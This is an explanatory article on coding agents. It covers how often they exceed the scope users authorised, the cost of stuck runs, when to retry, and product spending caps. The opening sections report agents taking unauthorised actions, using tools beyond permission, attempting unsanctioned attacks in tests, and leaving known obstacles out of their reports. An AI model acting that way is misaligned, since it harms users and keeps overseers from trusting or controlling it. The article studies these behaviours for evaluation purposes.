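That paper's benchmark has 500 scenarios. Each combines an ordinary request with one or more traps, which are actions that would exceed what the user authorised. The agent can complete every request without triggering a trap. An action counts as overeager if the prompt didn't authorise it, even implicitly, and it either changed something or read a sensitive location such as a folder of access keys. A program checks this using logs and copies of the files from before and after the run. A run counts once, however many traps the agent triggers.

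The researchers made about 7,500 runs with the products' permission checks switched off. They tested three models in all four products:

| Product | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

The same model went outside the scope of its task about 25 times as often in Claude Code as in OpenHands, so the harness affects how often an agent widens a task. The researchers attribute the difference to OpenHands asking before it continues, while the other three products proceed by default. The products also differ in their prompts and tools, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of asking first. OpenHands completed slightly more tasks than the others (about 75%, against 70% to 74%), which suggests that asking first needn't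 reduce the number of tasks completed, although the OpenHands figures exclude runs that timed out.

Every scenario contains a temptation to exceed the task's scope, so these percentages don't measure how often agents do so in everyday work. They are also probably a little too high. When a person checked 50 runs, about a quarter of those the program had flagged were acceptable. These errors all came from one type of scenario, and the program flagged every run that the person considered overeager.

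The researchers also tested whether stating the scope helps, by running 76 scenarios in Claude Code with and without a "scope of consent" paragraph in the prompt. Removing the paragraph raised the rate from 3.9% to 15.8% with Sonnet 4.6, and from zero to 17.1% with GLM-4.6. They conclude that agents given such a paragraph match their actions to its text instead of working out the boundaries themselves. That may be so, but the shorter prompt also contains less information, and a human contractor might make more mistakes with it too.

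The result is a reason to state the scope in a prompt, though the benefit may be smaller than these figures suggest. When the researchers also varied the wording, files and other features of the scenarios, the effect with GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6. With MiniMax-M2.7, the rate without the paragraph was 21.1% in one set of runs and 6.6% in another.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 on something closer to ordinary work. It had the new model continue real coding sessions from inside the company, starting from their opening portions, while another model simulated the results of tool calls. A monitor then rated each continuation from 0 to 4. Level 3 means misaligned behaviour that a reasonable user probably wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. The simulation was fairly realistic, since a judge comparing it with the original session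 picked the simulated one as real 42% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

GPT-5.6 Sol reached level 3 more often than GPT-5.5, and monitoring of actual internal use showed an increase of similar size. OpenAI describes the absolute rates as low. It suspects that the model's greater persistence at the highest effort settings is part of the cause, and says the effects can be stronger when the system prompt emphasises sustained persistence. OpenAI therefore directly links persistence instructions to scope widening, even though it has reason to play the link down. However, it doesn't report an experiment that changed only the instruction, so the size of the effect is unknown.

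A separate test in the same system card measured whether models could finish a task without overwriting changes that testers had made to the user's files. Sol was slightly worse than GPT-5.5 at preserving those changes, but equally good at preserving them while completing the task, so it wasn't more careless in every respect.

OpenAI reported that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, was better than Sol at staying within authorised scope and had about half as many high-severity flags. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the counts as 34 for Astra and 73 for Sol in a simulation of 54,218 internal Codex tasks, or roughly 6 and 13 flags per 10,000 tasks. The flags cover every kind of severe misalignment, so they don't measure how often agents widen a task, and they leave out minor cases such as an unwanted refactor.

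In simulated cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, with OpenAI's standard safeguards off, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. A model can evidently improve on a company's routine coding work and still get worse where there is more incentive to overstep, so a team should test an agent on the kind of work the team does.

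### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" and that the way it reported its work to users was also a problem (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

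Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model sometimes continued a task without asking permission, and sometimes used external tools or services when that could be unsafe. It had also improved on what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it is still difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles.

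Users had complained of laziness in 2023, and here OpenAI held back a model that was less lazy but exceeded its permissions. Reducing the laziness may have caused the overreach, since the two changes appeared together and OpenAI had already suspected persistence in the case of GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI said it still had to investigate the cause, and the press reports give no rates for either behaviour. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that the company planned to keep the same base model and train it further with rewards for the correct behaviour.

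Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months after the cancellation. Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that it performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, especially those involving agents, but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. Agents often begin to widen a task when an obstacle blocks them, so a user who reads only the final report could miss the most useful warning. Users should also check the tool calls and the diff.

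## Working out what a stuck run costs

Each turn of a stuck run costs more than the last because the harness resends the whole conversation to the model. A run that is five times as long can therefore cost nearly twenty times as much. A user can estimate the cost before starting a run, and the same arithmetic can help explain an unexpected bill.

### The cost of resending the history

Let c be the number of tokens in the first prompt, which contains the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the user's request. Let d be the number that each turn adds, mostly tool results and the model's own output. The first turn sends c tokens, the second c + d, the third c + 2d, and turn n sends c + (n − 1)d. The numbers from 0 to n − 1 add up to n(n − 1)/2, so the whole run sends:

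total input = nc + dn(n − 1)/2

Suppose c is 20,000 and d is 5,000. A run of 20 turns sends 400,000 + 950,000 = 1.35 million input tokens, and a run of 100 turns sends 2 million + 24.75 million = 26.75 million. At an illustrative price of $4 per million tokens, the two runs cost $5.40 and $107. Prices differ between models and change often, so a real estimate needs the provider's current price.

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the growth in input tokens as exponential. But if each turn adds about the same number of tokens to the context, the growth is quadratic, so doubling the length of a long run nearly quadruples its cost.

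The last turns cost the most. In the example, the first turn costs 8 cents and the hundredth costs $2.06. If the agent got stuck at turn 20 and ran on to turn 100, it wasted $101.60, which is the total cost through turn 100 minus the total through turn 20.

Counting wasted steps therefore understates the wasted money. A run with the median values from *Failure as a Process* lasts 27 steps and is past recovery by about step 12. The steps after that point make up 56% of the run, but with this example's c and d, they would use 75% of its input tokens.

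The cost also depends on what the agent repeats. If it keeps running a short command that adds 500 tokens per turn, 100 turns cost $17.90. Long test logs cost much more, because the harness resends them in every later turn. One 10,000-token log from turn 10 of a 100-turn run goes into 90 more prompts, which adds 900,000 tokens, or $3.60. Having the test command print only failures is an easy way to save money.

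### Caching, compaction, output and subagents

Most providers use caching to reduce the cost of resending. The service stores its work on the part of the prompt it has already processed and charges much less to read that part again. If cached input costs a tenth of the normal price, and we ignore any extra charge for writing to the cache, the 100-turn run sends 515,000 new tokens at full price and 26.235 million cached tokens at $0.40 per million, for a total of $12.55.

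Compaction shortens the prompt itself by having the harness replace older history with a summary. Without it, the last prompt in the 100-turn run would contain 515,000 tokens, too many for a model with a 200,000-token context window. Suppose the harness compacts the conversation whenever the next prompt would exceed 200,000 tokens, and the shortened prompt starts at 30,000. The harness then compacts twice in 100 turns, and the run sends about 11.2 million tokens, including those in the two requests that read the old history to summarise it.

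| Input cost at $4 per million | 20 turns | 100 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Neither caching nor compaction | $5.40 | $107.00 |
| Caching only | $0.95 | $12.55 |
| Compaction only | $5.40 | $44.94 |
| Both | $0.95 | $6.56 |

Caching makes each token cheaper, but the number of tokens still grows quadratically. Some caches also expire after five minutes without use, so a slow test suite can outlast them. If that happened at turn 100 of the uncompacted run, the next request would cost about $2.06 instead of 22 cents.

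With compaction, the cost eventually grows at a steady rate, which is about $17 for every 35 turns without caching. But compaction also lets a stuck agent continue indefinitely, because the run no longer has to stop when the context window is full.

Output tokens usually cost more than input tokens, but their total grows only in proportion to the number of turns. If the model writes 1,000 tokens per turn at $20 per million, 100 turns add $2. That is small compared with $107, but nearly a quarter of the total when the run uses both caching and compaction.

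Subagents can make a job cheaper or more expensive. Without caching, one agent that runs for 100 turns costs $107, while five subagents that each start with 20,000 tokens and run for 20 turns cost $27 in total. If each subagent instead starts with a copy of a 200,000-token conversation, the total rises to $99. This is consistent with the account of the forum user who blamed copied conversations for the high cost of a run with 360 subagents.

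### What failed runs cost in practice

*SWE-Effi* (Fan, Vasilevski and colleagues, 2025) calls the growth of the prompt the "token snowball". It tested five harnesses with three models on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and found that failed runs usually used more tokens than successful ones, a pattern it calls "expensive failures".

The study's best-known figure is that a failed run uses over four times as many resources as a successful one. This describes a single pairing, SWE-agent with GPT-4o-mini. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) repeats it as a general average, but the results vary far too much for that:

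| Harness and model | Tokens per failed run | Tokens per successful run | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoCodeRover, GPT-4o-mini | 328,000 | 25,000 | 13.1 |
| SWE-agent, GPT-4o-mini | 8,867,000 | 1,865,000 | 4.8 |
| OpenHands, Llama 3.3 70B | 1,068,000 | 238,000 | 4.5 |
| OpenHands, Qwen3-32B | 424,000 | 211,000 | 2.0 |
| SWE-agent, Qwen3-32B | 519,000 | 383,000 | 1.4 |
| Agentless, GPT-4o-mini | 58,000 | 54,000 | 1.1 |
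| Agentless-mini, GPT-4o-mini | 33,500 | 44,000 | 0.8 |

Across all 15 pairings, the median ratio is about 1.6. A high ratio doesn't always mean an expensive failure. AutoCodeRover's failures with GPT-4o-mini used 13 times as many tokens as its successes, but still far fewer than a successful SWE-agent run with the same model.

The figure of 4.8 also depends on a small number of successful runs and on the spending limit. SWE-agent solved only 10% of the tasks with GPT-4o-mini, so the average for successful runs comes from about five of them. Fan and colleagues limited SWE-agent to $1 per task and say that GPT-4o-mini's low price let the agent make many more requests before reaching that limit. A lower limit would probably have reduced the ratio.

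With Agentless, where the model can't choose to continue, failed runs cost only slightly more than successful ones. This suggests that much of the extra cost of failed runs in the other harnesses came from agents working longer, though harder tasks surely account for some of it.

Cost per solved task is more useful for budgeting than the ratio. If an agent solves a share p of its tasks, it fails (1 − p)/p times for every success. SWE-agent with GPT-4o-mini failed nine times per success and used about 82 million tokens per solved task. With Qwen3-32B, which solved 28% of its tasks, it used about 1.7 million. If only successful runs were counted, the difference would be only about fivefold.

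In a newer and larger study, Bai and colleagues ran eight models in OpenHands four times each on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. For the same model and task, the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest on average, and up to 30 times as much in extreme cases. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then levelled off.

The expensive runs also contained many more repeated views and edits of the same file, which fits the idea that agents spent the extra money repeating work. Task difficulty can't explain the difference, because the comparison is between runs of the same task. But the repetition didn't necessarily cause the failures, since an early wrong diagnosis could cause both.

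Models differ in how many extra tokens they use on tasks they can't solve. Bai and colleagues compared 100 tasks that every model failed with 230 that every model solved. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 used fewer than 0.5 million extra tokens on the unsolved tasks, while Kimi K2 used about 2 million extra. The researchers suggest that models lack a reliable way to recognise an unsolvable task and stop.

The cost of a stuck run also depends on the harness. *Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers* (2026) tested agents on bugs in LLVM, a widely used set of tools for building compilers. With one harness, most failed runs continued until they reached a limit of 5 million tokens, 25 edits or 25 tests. With another, nearly half of the failed runs ended at a limit, but in many of the rest the agent stopped and said it couldn't fix the bug.

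Long tasks make all these amounts larger. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of software tasks that take agents several hours, the median run used 7.6 million tokens and the largest used 877.4 million. At $4 per million tokens without caching, those runs would cost about $30 and $3,500. Most of the tokens were earlier history sent again. *SWE-Marathon* also ranked the runs on each task by token use. The fifth that used the fewest tokens passed 11.3% of the time, and the fifth that used the most passed 8.3%.

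A high token count doesn't show that a run failed. *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* compared setups that all passed every test and found that their total token use differed by a factor of 12.8. The amount of text in the model's context at any moment differed by a factor of only 1.8, so most of the difference in total use must have come from how often the harness sent that text.

Bai and colleagues asked models to predict their token use before starting a task. The correlation between predicted and actual tokens was never higher than 0.39, and the predictions were consistently too low. A team will probably get a better cost estimate by taking c and d from the logs of its own past runs than by asking the agent.

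### Two bills from agents that got stuck

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user-reported failures, found that 15.4% of reports described an agent that kept running or using resources without meaningful progress, while only 4.5% described one that stopped too early. These are shares of complaints, not of runs, and people may be more likely to complain about a bill than about unfinished work. Few individual cases come with good evidence of what happened.

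*AI makes mistakes, too* (Albergotti, 2026) is one of the better accounts of a stuck run, written by a journalist who paid the bill himself. He asked OpenAI's Codex to revive an ambitious project after a glitch had erased his chats, and the agent began reviewing the same data over and over. It was running on a computer he used remotely, and he wasn't checking it while he travelled in Europe.

He had let Codex buy more credit automatically, $5 at a time, with no limit. On some days it bought credit more than 20 times. The total was just under $500, and OpenAI did not refund him.

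The evidence for the amount and the repeated charges is first-hand, but the cause is less certain. The explanation he got from Codex, which had written the project's prompt, was that the agent had taken the prompt "too literally". A model's explanation of an earlier run is weak evidence unless someone checks it against the trajectory. The agent was reviewing data, not repairing code, so the case shows how a loop in a coding tool can become expensive, but not how often failing fixes become expensive.

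The second case is much larger and involved an accounting agent rather than a coding agent. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) cites a case study in a report by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. The agent entered a loop, made more than 15,000 expensive API calls (requests to other software services) in less than an hour, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges, and disrupted live business transactions.

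Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, adds that the agent was correcting a financial-services company's ledger when it met an empty value that its formatting tool couldn't handle, and that it kept trying to correct the record. Churchill attributes these details to the same report, but he is a secondary source, and the company is unnamed.

Resending a growing history probably doesn't explain this bill by itself. The agent made more than four calls per second, at an average of about $3.33 each. At $4 per million tokens, that would buy more than 800,000 input tokens per call, and a single agent that waits for each reply could hardly process four such prompts per second. Either many calls ran in parallel or the bill also included services other than the model. Neither article says which, but someone setting a budget needs to know, because a limit on model tokens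 wouldn't stop charges from another service.

A surprise bill may come from account theft rather than from the owner's agent. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports charges of up to $1 million from criminals who ran models through stolen accounts.

### Large bills from planned use

Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in the first four months of the year. Its chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, blamed the growing use of AI coding tools, particularly Claude Code, according to Outlook Business' *Uber Caps AI Tool Usage After Exhausting Yearly Budget*. The company later limited what each employee could spend on AI tools.

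The available figures suggest that the unplanned overspending came from rapid adoption rather than stuck agents. IT Masters Mag's *El caso Uber* reports that the share of Uber engineers counted as users of coding agents rose from 32% in February to 84% in March. The finance chief said the company had set its budget in November and underestimated the effect of AI tools.

The average cost was $150 to $250 per engineer per month, which would pay for only one or two of the example's 100-turn runs without caching. Heavy users cost between $500 and $2,000. Naga spent $1,200 in a two-hour demonstration, though he was presumably supervising it.

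Uber also ranked its engineers by how much they used Claude Code, which gave them a reason to use more tokens than the work needed. Some of the spending may therefore have been wasteful even if no agent was stuck. Maruccia, in *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months*, reports that the chief operating officer couldn't connect the use of such tools with useful features for customers. That doubt about the value of the work would apply even if every run had ended promptly. Mills (2026), in *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps*, reports that by August Uber had cut its AI costs while its usage went up.

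Peter Steinberger, who created the open-source agent project OpenClaw, had a larger bill than either of the stuck agents, and he had planned for it. He now works at OpenAI, which pays for his usage. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw creator burned through $1.3 million in OpenAI API tokens* reports that the bill for 30 days was $1,305,088.81, covering 603 billion tokens and 7.6 million requests from about 100 Codex instances that a team of three ran. The Decoder's *For $1.3 million a month* says that the agents reviewed proposed changes, looked for security holes, removed duplicate bug reports and wrote fixes.

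These figures average about 79,000 tokens and 17 cents per request. A run of about 25 turns in the earlier example would have the same average prompt size, so these requests don't look like the end of very long runs. The bill was high because there were so many requests. Each instance made about 2,500 per day, or one every 34 seconds.

Some of the 100 agents may have been stuck for hours while the others did short, useful jobs, and the average would not show it. *How To (Not) Spend $10k/wk on Coding Agents*, an account by a developer who uses such agents, warns that running them in the cloud can let wasteful work go unnoticed. To find a stuck agent, the team would need the number of requests and the prompt sizes for each run, not just the monthly total.

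## Deciding how many attempts to allow

After a failed attempt, an agent can try again in the same conversation, start over in a new one, ask the user, or abandon the task. An instruction to stop after three failures may allow too many attempts for a trivial task and too few for a valuable one. A better limit depends on how likely the next attempt is to succeed and how its cost compares with the value of success.

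### The one-step rule

Another attempt is worth making while:

chance that the next attempt succeeds × value of success > cost of the attempt

The value is what the user would gain compared with abandoning the task. The cost includes tokens, test time and anyone's time spent waiting.

The rule is based only on the next attempt. This is sound if the chance of success falls with each failure and the cost per attempt doesn't fall, because once an attempt isn't worth its cost, no later one will be either.

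The one-step rule can stop an agent too early when an attempt would make the next one more likely to work. Suppose an attempt costs $1.50 and has a 5% chance of a success worth $20, so its average return is only $1. It would also produce a log that gives the next attempt a 50% chance of success. The rule would stop the agent before the first attempt, although the two attempts together would gain about $7.60 on average after costs.

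The problem of deciding when to stop is much older than coding agents. *CaRT* (2025), a paper on teaching language models to recognize when they have enough information, cites work on the timing of medical treatment and natural resource harvesting. It notes that choosing the best stopping point depends on accurate estimates of value. For a coding agent, the chance of success is usually the hardest part of that value to estimate.

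### An invented example

Suppose there is a 70% chance that an agent can fix a bug at all, and that if it can, each attempt has a 40% chance of succeeding. Each failed attempt then makes it more likely that the agent can't fix the bug.

The chance that the bug is solvable and the first k attempts fail is 0.7 × 0.6^k. The chance that it is unsolvable is 0.3. After k failures, the next attempt therefore succeeds with probability:

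0.4 × 0.7(0.6^k) / (0.7(0.6^k) + 0.3)

Success is worth $20, and each attempt costs $1.50.

| Failures so far | Chance the bug is solvable | Chance the next attempt succeeds | Average value of the next attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 28% | $5.60 |
| 1 | 58% | 23.3% | $4.67 |
| 2 | 46% | 18.3% | $3.65 |
| 3 | 34% | 13.4% | $2.68 |
| 4 | 23% | 9.3% | $1.86 |
| 5 | 15% | 6.1% | $1.23 |

After four failures, another attempt is worth $1.86 on average, more than the $1.50 it costs, so the agent should make it. After five, another attempt is worth less than it costs, so the agent should stop. The $7.50 already spent doesn't affect this decision, because stopping won't recover it.

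A limit of five gains an average of $8.24 per task after costs. Limits of four and six gain $8.10 and $8.14, so being off by one hardly matters. A limit of one gains only $4.10, and a limit of ten gains $6.81. With no limit, the agent would keep spending money on the 30% of bugs it can't solve.

An agent may do better to stop earlier if it can ask the user for help. Suppose a question takes $5 of the user's time and leads to a fix half the time, so asking is worth $5 on average. A successful attempt gains only $15 more than asking. The next attempt is worthwhile only if it has at least a 10% chance of success, so the agent should ask after the fourth failure.

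### Rising costs, new information and damage

The example keeps the cost of each attempt at $1.50, but attempts in the same conversation get more expensive because the history is resent each turn. With the earlier figures of 20,000 tokens in the first prompt, 5,000 more per turn and $4 per million tokens, without caching, the first five-turn attempt costs $0.60 and the fifth costs $2.60. At these costs, the agent should stop after the fourth failure.

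New information can justify either more attempts or fewer. Suppose that after the fifth failure, the agent gets an error message that is four times as likely to appear when a bug is solvable as when it is not. The chance that the bug is solvable rises from 15% to 42%, and the next attempt has a 16.8% chance of success. That justifies up to three more attempts. If the agent instead discovers that it has no permission to edit the source, its chance of success drops to zero and it should stop, even if it has failed only once.

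The example also assumes that attempts at a solvable bug are independent, but an agent that has settled on the wrong cause may base several edits on it. In the extreme case, every attempt in a conversation shares the same wrong diagnosis, so a second attempt has no chance of fixing the bug, while a fresh start still has the 23.3% chance in the table.

Fresh attempts aren't fully independent either, because they face the same task. *Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) reports that USEagent, a software engineering agent, solved 33.2% of tasks on the first try and 49.5% within five tries. If the tries were independent, it should have solved 86.7% within five. Assuming a 33.2% chance of success on every try would therefore greatly overstate the value of continuing.

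The invented model matches both USEagent figures if about half of the tasks are solvable and each try at a solvable task has a two-thirds chance of success. The chance of success on a task would then fall from 33% on the first try to about 7% on the third, if the first two failed. Two figures aren't enough to test the model, but they show how quickly the returns could fall.

An attempt can also do damage. If each attempt has a 5% chance of breaking something that takes $10 of an engineer's time to repair, the expected cost of an attempt rises by 50 cents to $2. At that cost, the agent in the example should stop after four failures. Undoing each failed edit before the next attempt reduces this risk, but some actions can't be undone.

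A common case is a timeout, where the agent sends a command to another service, such as one that publishes a package, and gets no answer. A retry could publish the package twice if the first command went through, but stopping would leave the task unfinished if it didn't. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) treats a retry as justified if there is proof that the first call never ran, or if the service guarantees that it will ignore a repeated call with the same key.

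This works only if the agent reuses the original key. When the prompt described an additional key as a "Candidate recovery key", GPT-5.6 Luna reused the original key in only 10 of 40 decisions, compared with 39 of 40 when the description was more neutral. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra always reused it. For actions like these, it would be safer for the harness to manage the key than the model.

### Evidence on repeated repair

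In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023), Olausson, Inala and colleagues tested how well Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could debug their own code on short programming problems. After accounting for the compute used by the repairs, they found that the gains were often modest and sometimes absent. Feedback from a stronger model produced much larger gains, and a small study found a similar benefit from human feedback. This suggests that poor diagnosis held the models back, and that another attempt helps more when it comes with better feedback.

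Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, measured how quickly the returns fall. They gave 18 models the short Python problems in a benchmark called HumanEval, and let each model make one initial attempt and up to five repairs. They then fitted a curve to the effectiveness of each attempt:

E(t) = E₀e^(−λt)

E₀ is the share of problems solved on the first attempt, t is the number of repair attempts, and λ is the rate at which effectiveness decays. Effectiveness halves every ln 2/λ attempts. Devstral, a 24-billion-parameter coding model, had a λ of 0.64, so its effectiveness halved about once per attempt. It solved 84.1% of the problems on the first attempt and 94.5% after all six.

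Adnan and Kuhn conclude that most models lose 60–80% of their debugging capability within two or three attempts. The curve they fitted to this decline matched 13 models very well and three poorly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model in the study, solved every problem in about two attempts, which left too little data to fit a curve.

The decline in Adnan and Kuhn's data could happen without any model getting worse at debugging, so "losing capability" is a doubtful description of it. Models solve the easier problems first, which leaves harder ones for later attempts. In the invented example, the agent's chance of success falls from 28% on its first attempt to 9.3% on its fifth, even though it remains just as good at fixing solvable bugs.

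The index is also a poor source for a limit on a coding agent today. Most of the models were small or old even in 2025, and writing one function is much simpler than fixing a bug in a large repository. (A peer-reviewed journal has published the work under the title *Measuring and mitigating debugging effectiveness decay in code language models*.)

### When to start afresh

A fresh start removes failed reasoning that might mislead the agent and makes the prompt short and cheap again, but the agent also loses whatever it had learned.

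Adnan and Kuhn tested fresh starts with nine of the models, keeping the total at six attempts. They deleted the conversation at a point set by the decay curve and gave the model only the original problem. When they restarted after an estimated 80% loss of effectiveness, all nine models solved more problems, with a median gain of about 3 percentage points. Llama 3.1 gained the most, going from 72.6% to 81.7%. Restarting earlier, at an estimated 50% loss, helped seven models and slightly hurt two.

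This is better evidence than the decay curve against continuing in the same conversation, because the number of attempts stayed the same. But restarting often solved only a few more problems, and Adnan and Kuhn chose the restart points using results from the same benchmark.

Yang argues for fresh starts with a mathematical model. The first attempt succeeds with probability p₀, and each retry in the same conversation with a lower probability p₁, because earlier failures contaminate the prompt. The chance of success within K attempts is:

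p₀ + (1 − p₀)[1 − (1 − p₁)^(K−1)]

Yang applies this to a coding agent from the company Verdent, which solved 76.1% of tasks on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. That gives p₁ = 0.113. Yang presents the close fit as validation, but the model had to fit because Yang calculated p₁ from those same two figures. The tasks left after the first attempt could also have been harder. Yang estimates that clearing the conversation would solve 21% more tasks, but this assumes that fresh attempts are independent, which the USEagent figures contradict.

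In real repositories, restarting a failing run from scratch can work less well than letting the new run use the old one's edits. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, used a small model to predict which runs on SWE-bench Verified would fail, then stopped those runs and started new ones. Without restarts, Qwen3.6-27B solved 66.6% of tasks. Restarting from scratch raised this to only 66.8%. When the new run could inspect the old run's edits and apply or discard them, the rate rose to 71.8%.

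These figures come from a setting that wrongly stopped about a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded. Of those wrongly stopped runs, 27.5% failed when restarted from scratch, compared with 8.8% when the old edits were available. Keeping the edits therefore protected good work as well as helping the agent recover from bad runs.

The better method used 43.8% more tokens overall and solved 5.2 more tasks per hundred. Each additional solved task therefore required about as many extra tokens as 8.4 ordinary runs, so the method is worthwhile only if a solution is worth more than those tokens. Restarting from scratch required about 91 runs' worth of extra tokens for each additional solved task.

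Wang and colleagues gave the new run the earlier edits but not the old conversation, because they had noticed that long written summaries made a new run stick to the earlier faulty reasoning. They don't report figures for this, but it seems sensible for a handover to list test results and failed edits, and to keep the old agent's theories short or leave them out.

### When longer runs pay off

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) give stronger evidence for persistence in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, allowing repeated submissions and far more tokens than usual. Letting an agent submit again raised the share of tasks solved by 14.4 percentage points on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of long software tasks, and by 10.4 points on Terminal-Bench.

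On SWE-Bench Pro, agents made 90% of this gain within three or four submissions. On Terminal-Bench, they needed five submissions if told whether each one was correct, and 14 if not. A submission is larger than an attempt as defined here, because an agent may edit and test its code many times before submitting. The scores also count a task as solved if any submission was correct, but an ordinary user would have to know which one to keep.

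Extra tokens helped less once the budget was large. On SWE-Bench Pro, raising the budget from 16 million tokens to 30 million added only 0.3 points. More than 90% of the unsolved runs ended because the agent kept submitting essentially the same answer, so a larger budget would probably not have solved them. On Terminal-Bench, however, all six models were still improving at the limit of 10 million tokens.

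McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten shorter runs that shared the same total budget. With the full budget, at least one of the ten runs succeeded on 70.1% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks, compared with 67.3% for a single run. Splitting the budget helped only when the total was large enough for each short run to make progress. Newer models gained less from splitting, and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse on Terminal-Bench with ten short runs than with one long run. Advice to restart early may therefore suit current models less well than the models Adnan and Kuhn tested.

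Other recent results show diminishing returns. *SWE-Shift* (2026) tests agents in a workspace that changes while they work. Each doubling of the budget up to 4 million tokens added between 0.79 and 2.67 points to the success rate. Raising it from 4 million to 16 million added less than 0.3 points, and the rate was still at most 12%. *BeyondSWE* (2026), whose tasks go beyond fixing bugs in one repository, found that performance levelled off or declined at high token use, where many runs appeared to be stuck in repeated searches or ineffective repairs.

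Persistence is easiest to justify on large projects where the agent can measure its progress. Epoch AI worked with METR to build *MirrorCode*, a benchmark in which models must recreate an entire program without its source code. Claude Opus 4.7 recreated a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251, passing all but one of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need two to 17 weeks.

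If two weeks of an engineer's time costs $5,000, the $251 run would be worth starting even if its chance of success were only 5%. Epoch AI says many benchmarks allow $10 at most, a limit that would have stopped the run almost immediately. The model may have seen the original program in training, though, so its chance of success on a private project could be lower. Epoch AI also describes a run that lasted 19 days and cost $2,600, but doesn't say whether it succeeded.

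Some tasks, such as speeding up a program, have no single point of success. *Agentic Auto-Scheduling* (2025) studied models that did this by reorganising the program's loops. The models often stopped too early, after either one large improvement or several failures. The researchers could prompt them to continue, and also restarted the work several times. For such tasks, the value in the one-step rule is the expected further improvement, and the agent can keep its best version if the next attempt fails.

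Money may be better spent on a stronger model than on more attempts. *OpenRUA* (2026), which had coding agents control robots, reports that Sonnet 5 succeeded 24% of the time with a median of 301 turns, while Fable 5.1 succeeded 75% of the time with a median of 73. The tasks weren't programming, so the size of the difference may not carry over. Still, a team should compare the cost per success before giving a cheaper model more attempts.

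A team can use its past runs to estimate how likely another attempt is to succeed. For each number of failures, it can calculate the share of next attempts that succeeded. This is probably safer than relying on an agent's estimate of its own chances. If every run stops after three failures, however, the team can't learn from its logs how often a fourth attempt would have worked, so it should let a random sample of runs continue past the usual limit.

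## Setting hard limits on turns and spending in commercial products

A stopping rule in a prompt works only if the model follows it. With a hard limit, software counts the turns or spending and ends the run regardless of what the model decides. Commercial coding products offer several such limits, but some are off until someone sets them, and users can often continue past one with a single command.

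### Where a limit can sit

| Level | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call | A command may run for ten minutes | An agent that makes a thousand short calls |
| Turns | The agent may take 30 turns | Very expensive turns, or turns that start other agents |
| Session | A run may spend $5 | A script that resumes the session again and again |
| User | A developer may spend $200 a month | One run that uses up the month's money overnight |
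| Organisation | All developers together may spend $20,000 a month | A stuck agent whose spending is small next to the total |

A limit on a single action acts quickly but covers little. A ten-minute timeout stops a test run that hangs, but not an agent that spends all night rerunning a test that fails in two seconds. A limit on the whole organisation covers everything, but it may act only after most of the money is gone, and then it also stops people who did nothing wrong. In *Set each member's usage quota in the team version*, on Cursor's forum, bpzhang complained that one person's heavy use could leave a whole team without access. A reply confirmed that Cursor's Teams plans had spending alerts and a cap for the team, but no hard limits for individual members.

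A company can fill some of this gap with a gateway, a server that all its requests to models pass through. Cloudflare describes giving each agent a named identity in its gateway, so that a budget can limit one agent without affecting the others. When a user's budget runs out, the gateway either blocks further requests or sends them to a cheaper model. Blocking is the better choice for a stuck agent, since a cheaper model would probably continue the same failing work.

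None of these limits measures progress, so they work best as a backstop for rules that use better evidence.

### The turn cap and dollar cap in Anthropic's Agent SDK

Anthropic's Agent SDK lets developers build Claude Code's agent cycle into their own programs. Developers can cap the number of turns (`max_turns`) and the dollars spent (`max_budget_usd`). Neither limit is set by default, although Anthropic calls setting a budget "a good default for production agents".

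The turn cap counts only turns that contain tool calls. In the earlier example of the failing tests in auth.ts, a cap of two would stop the agent after it had run the tests and read the files, but before it had edited anything.

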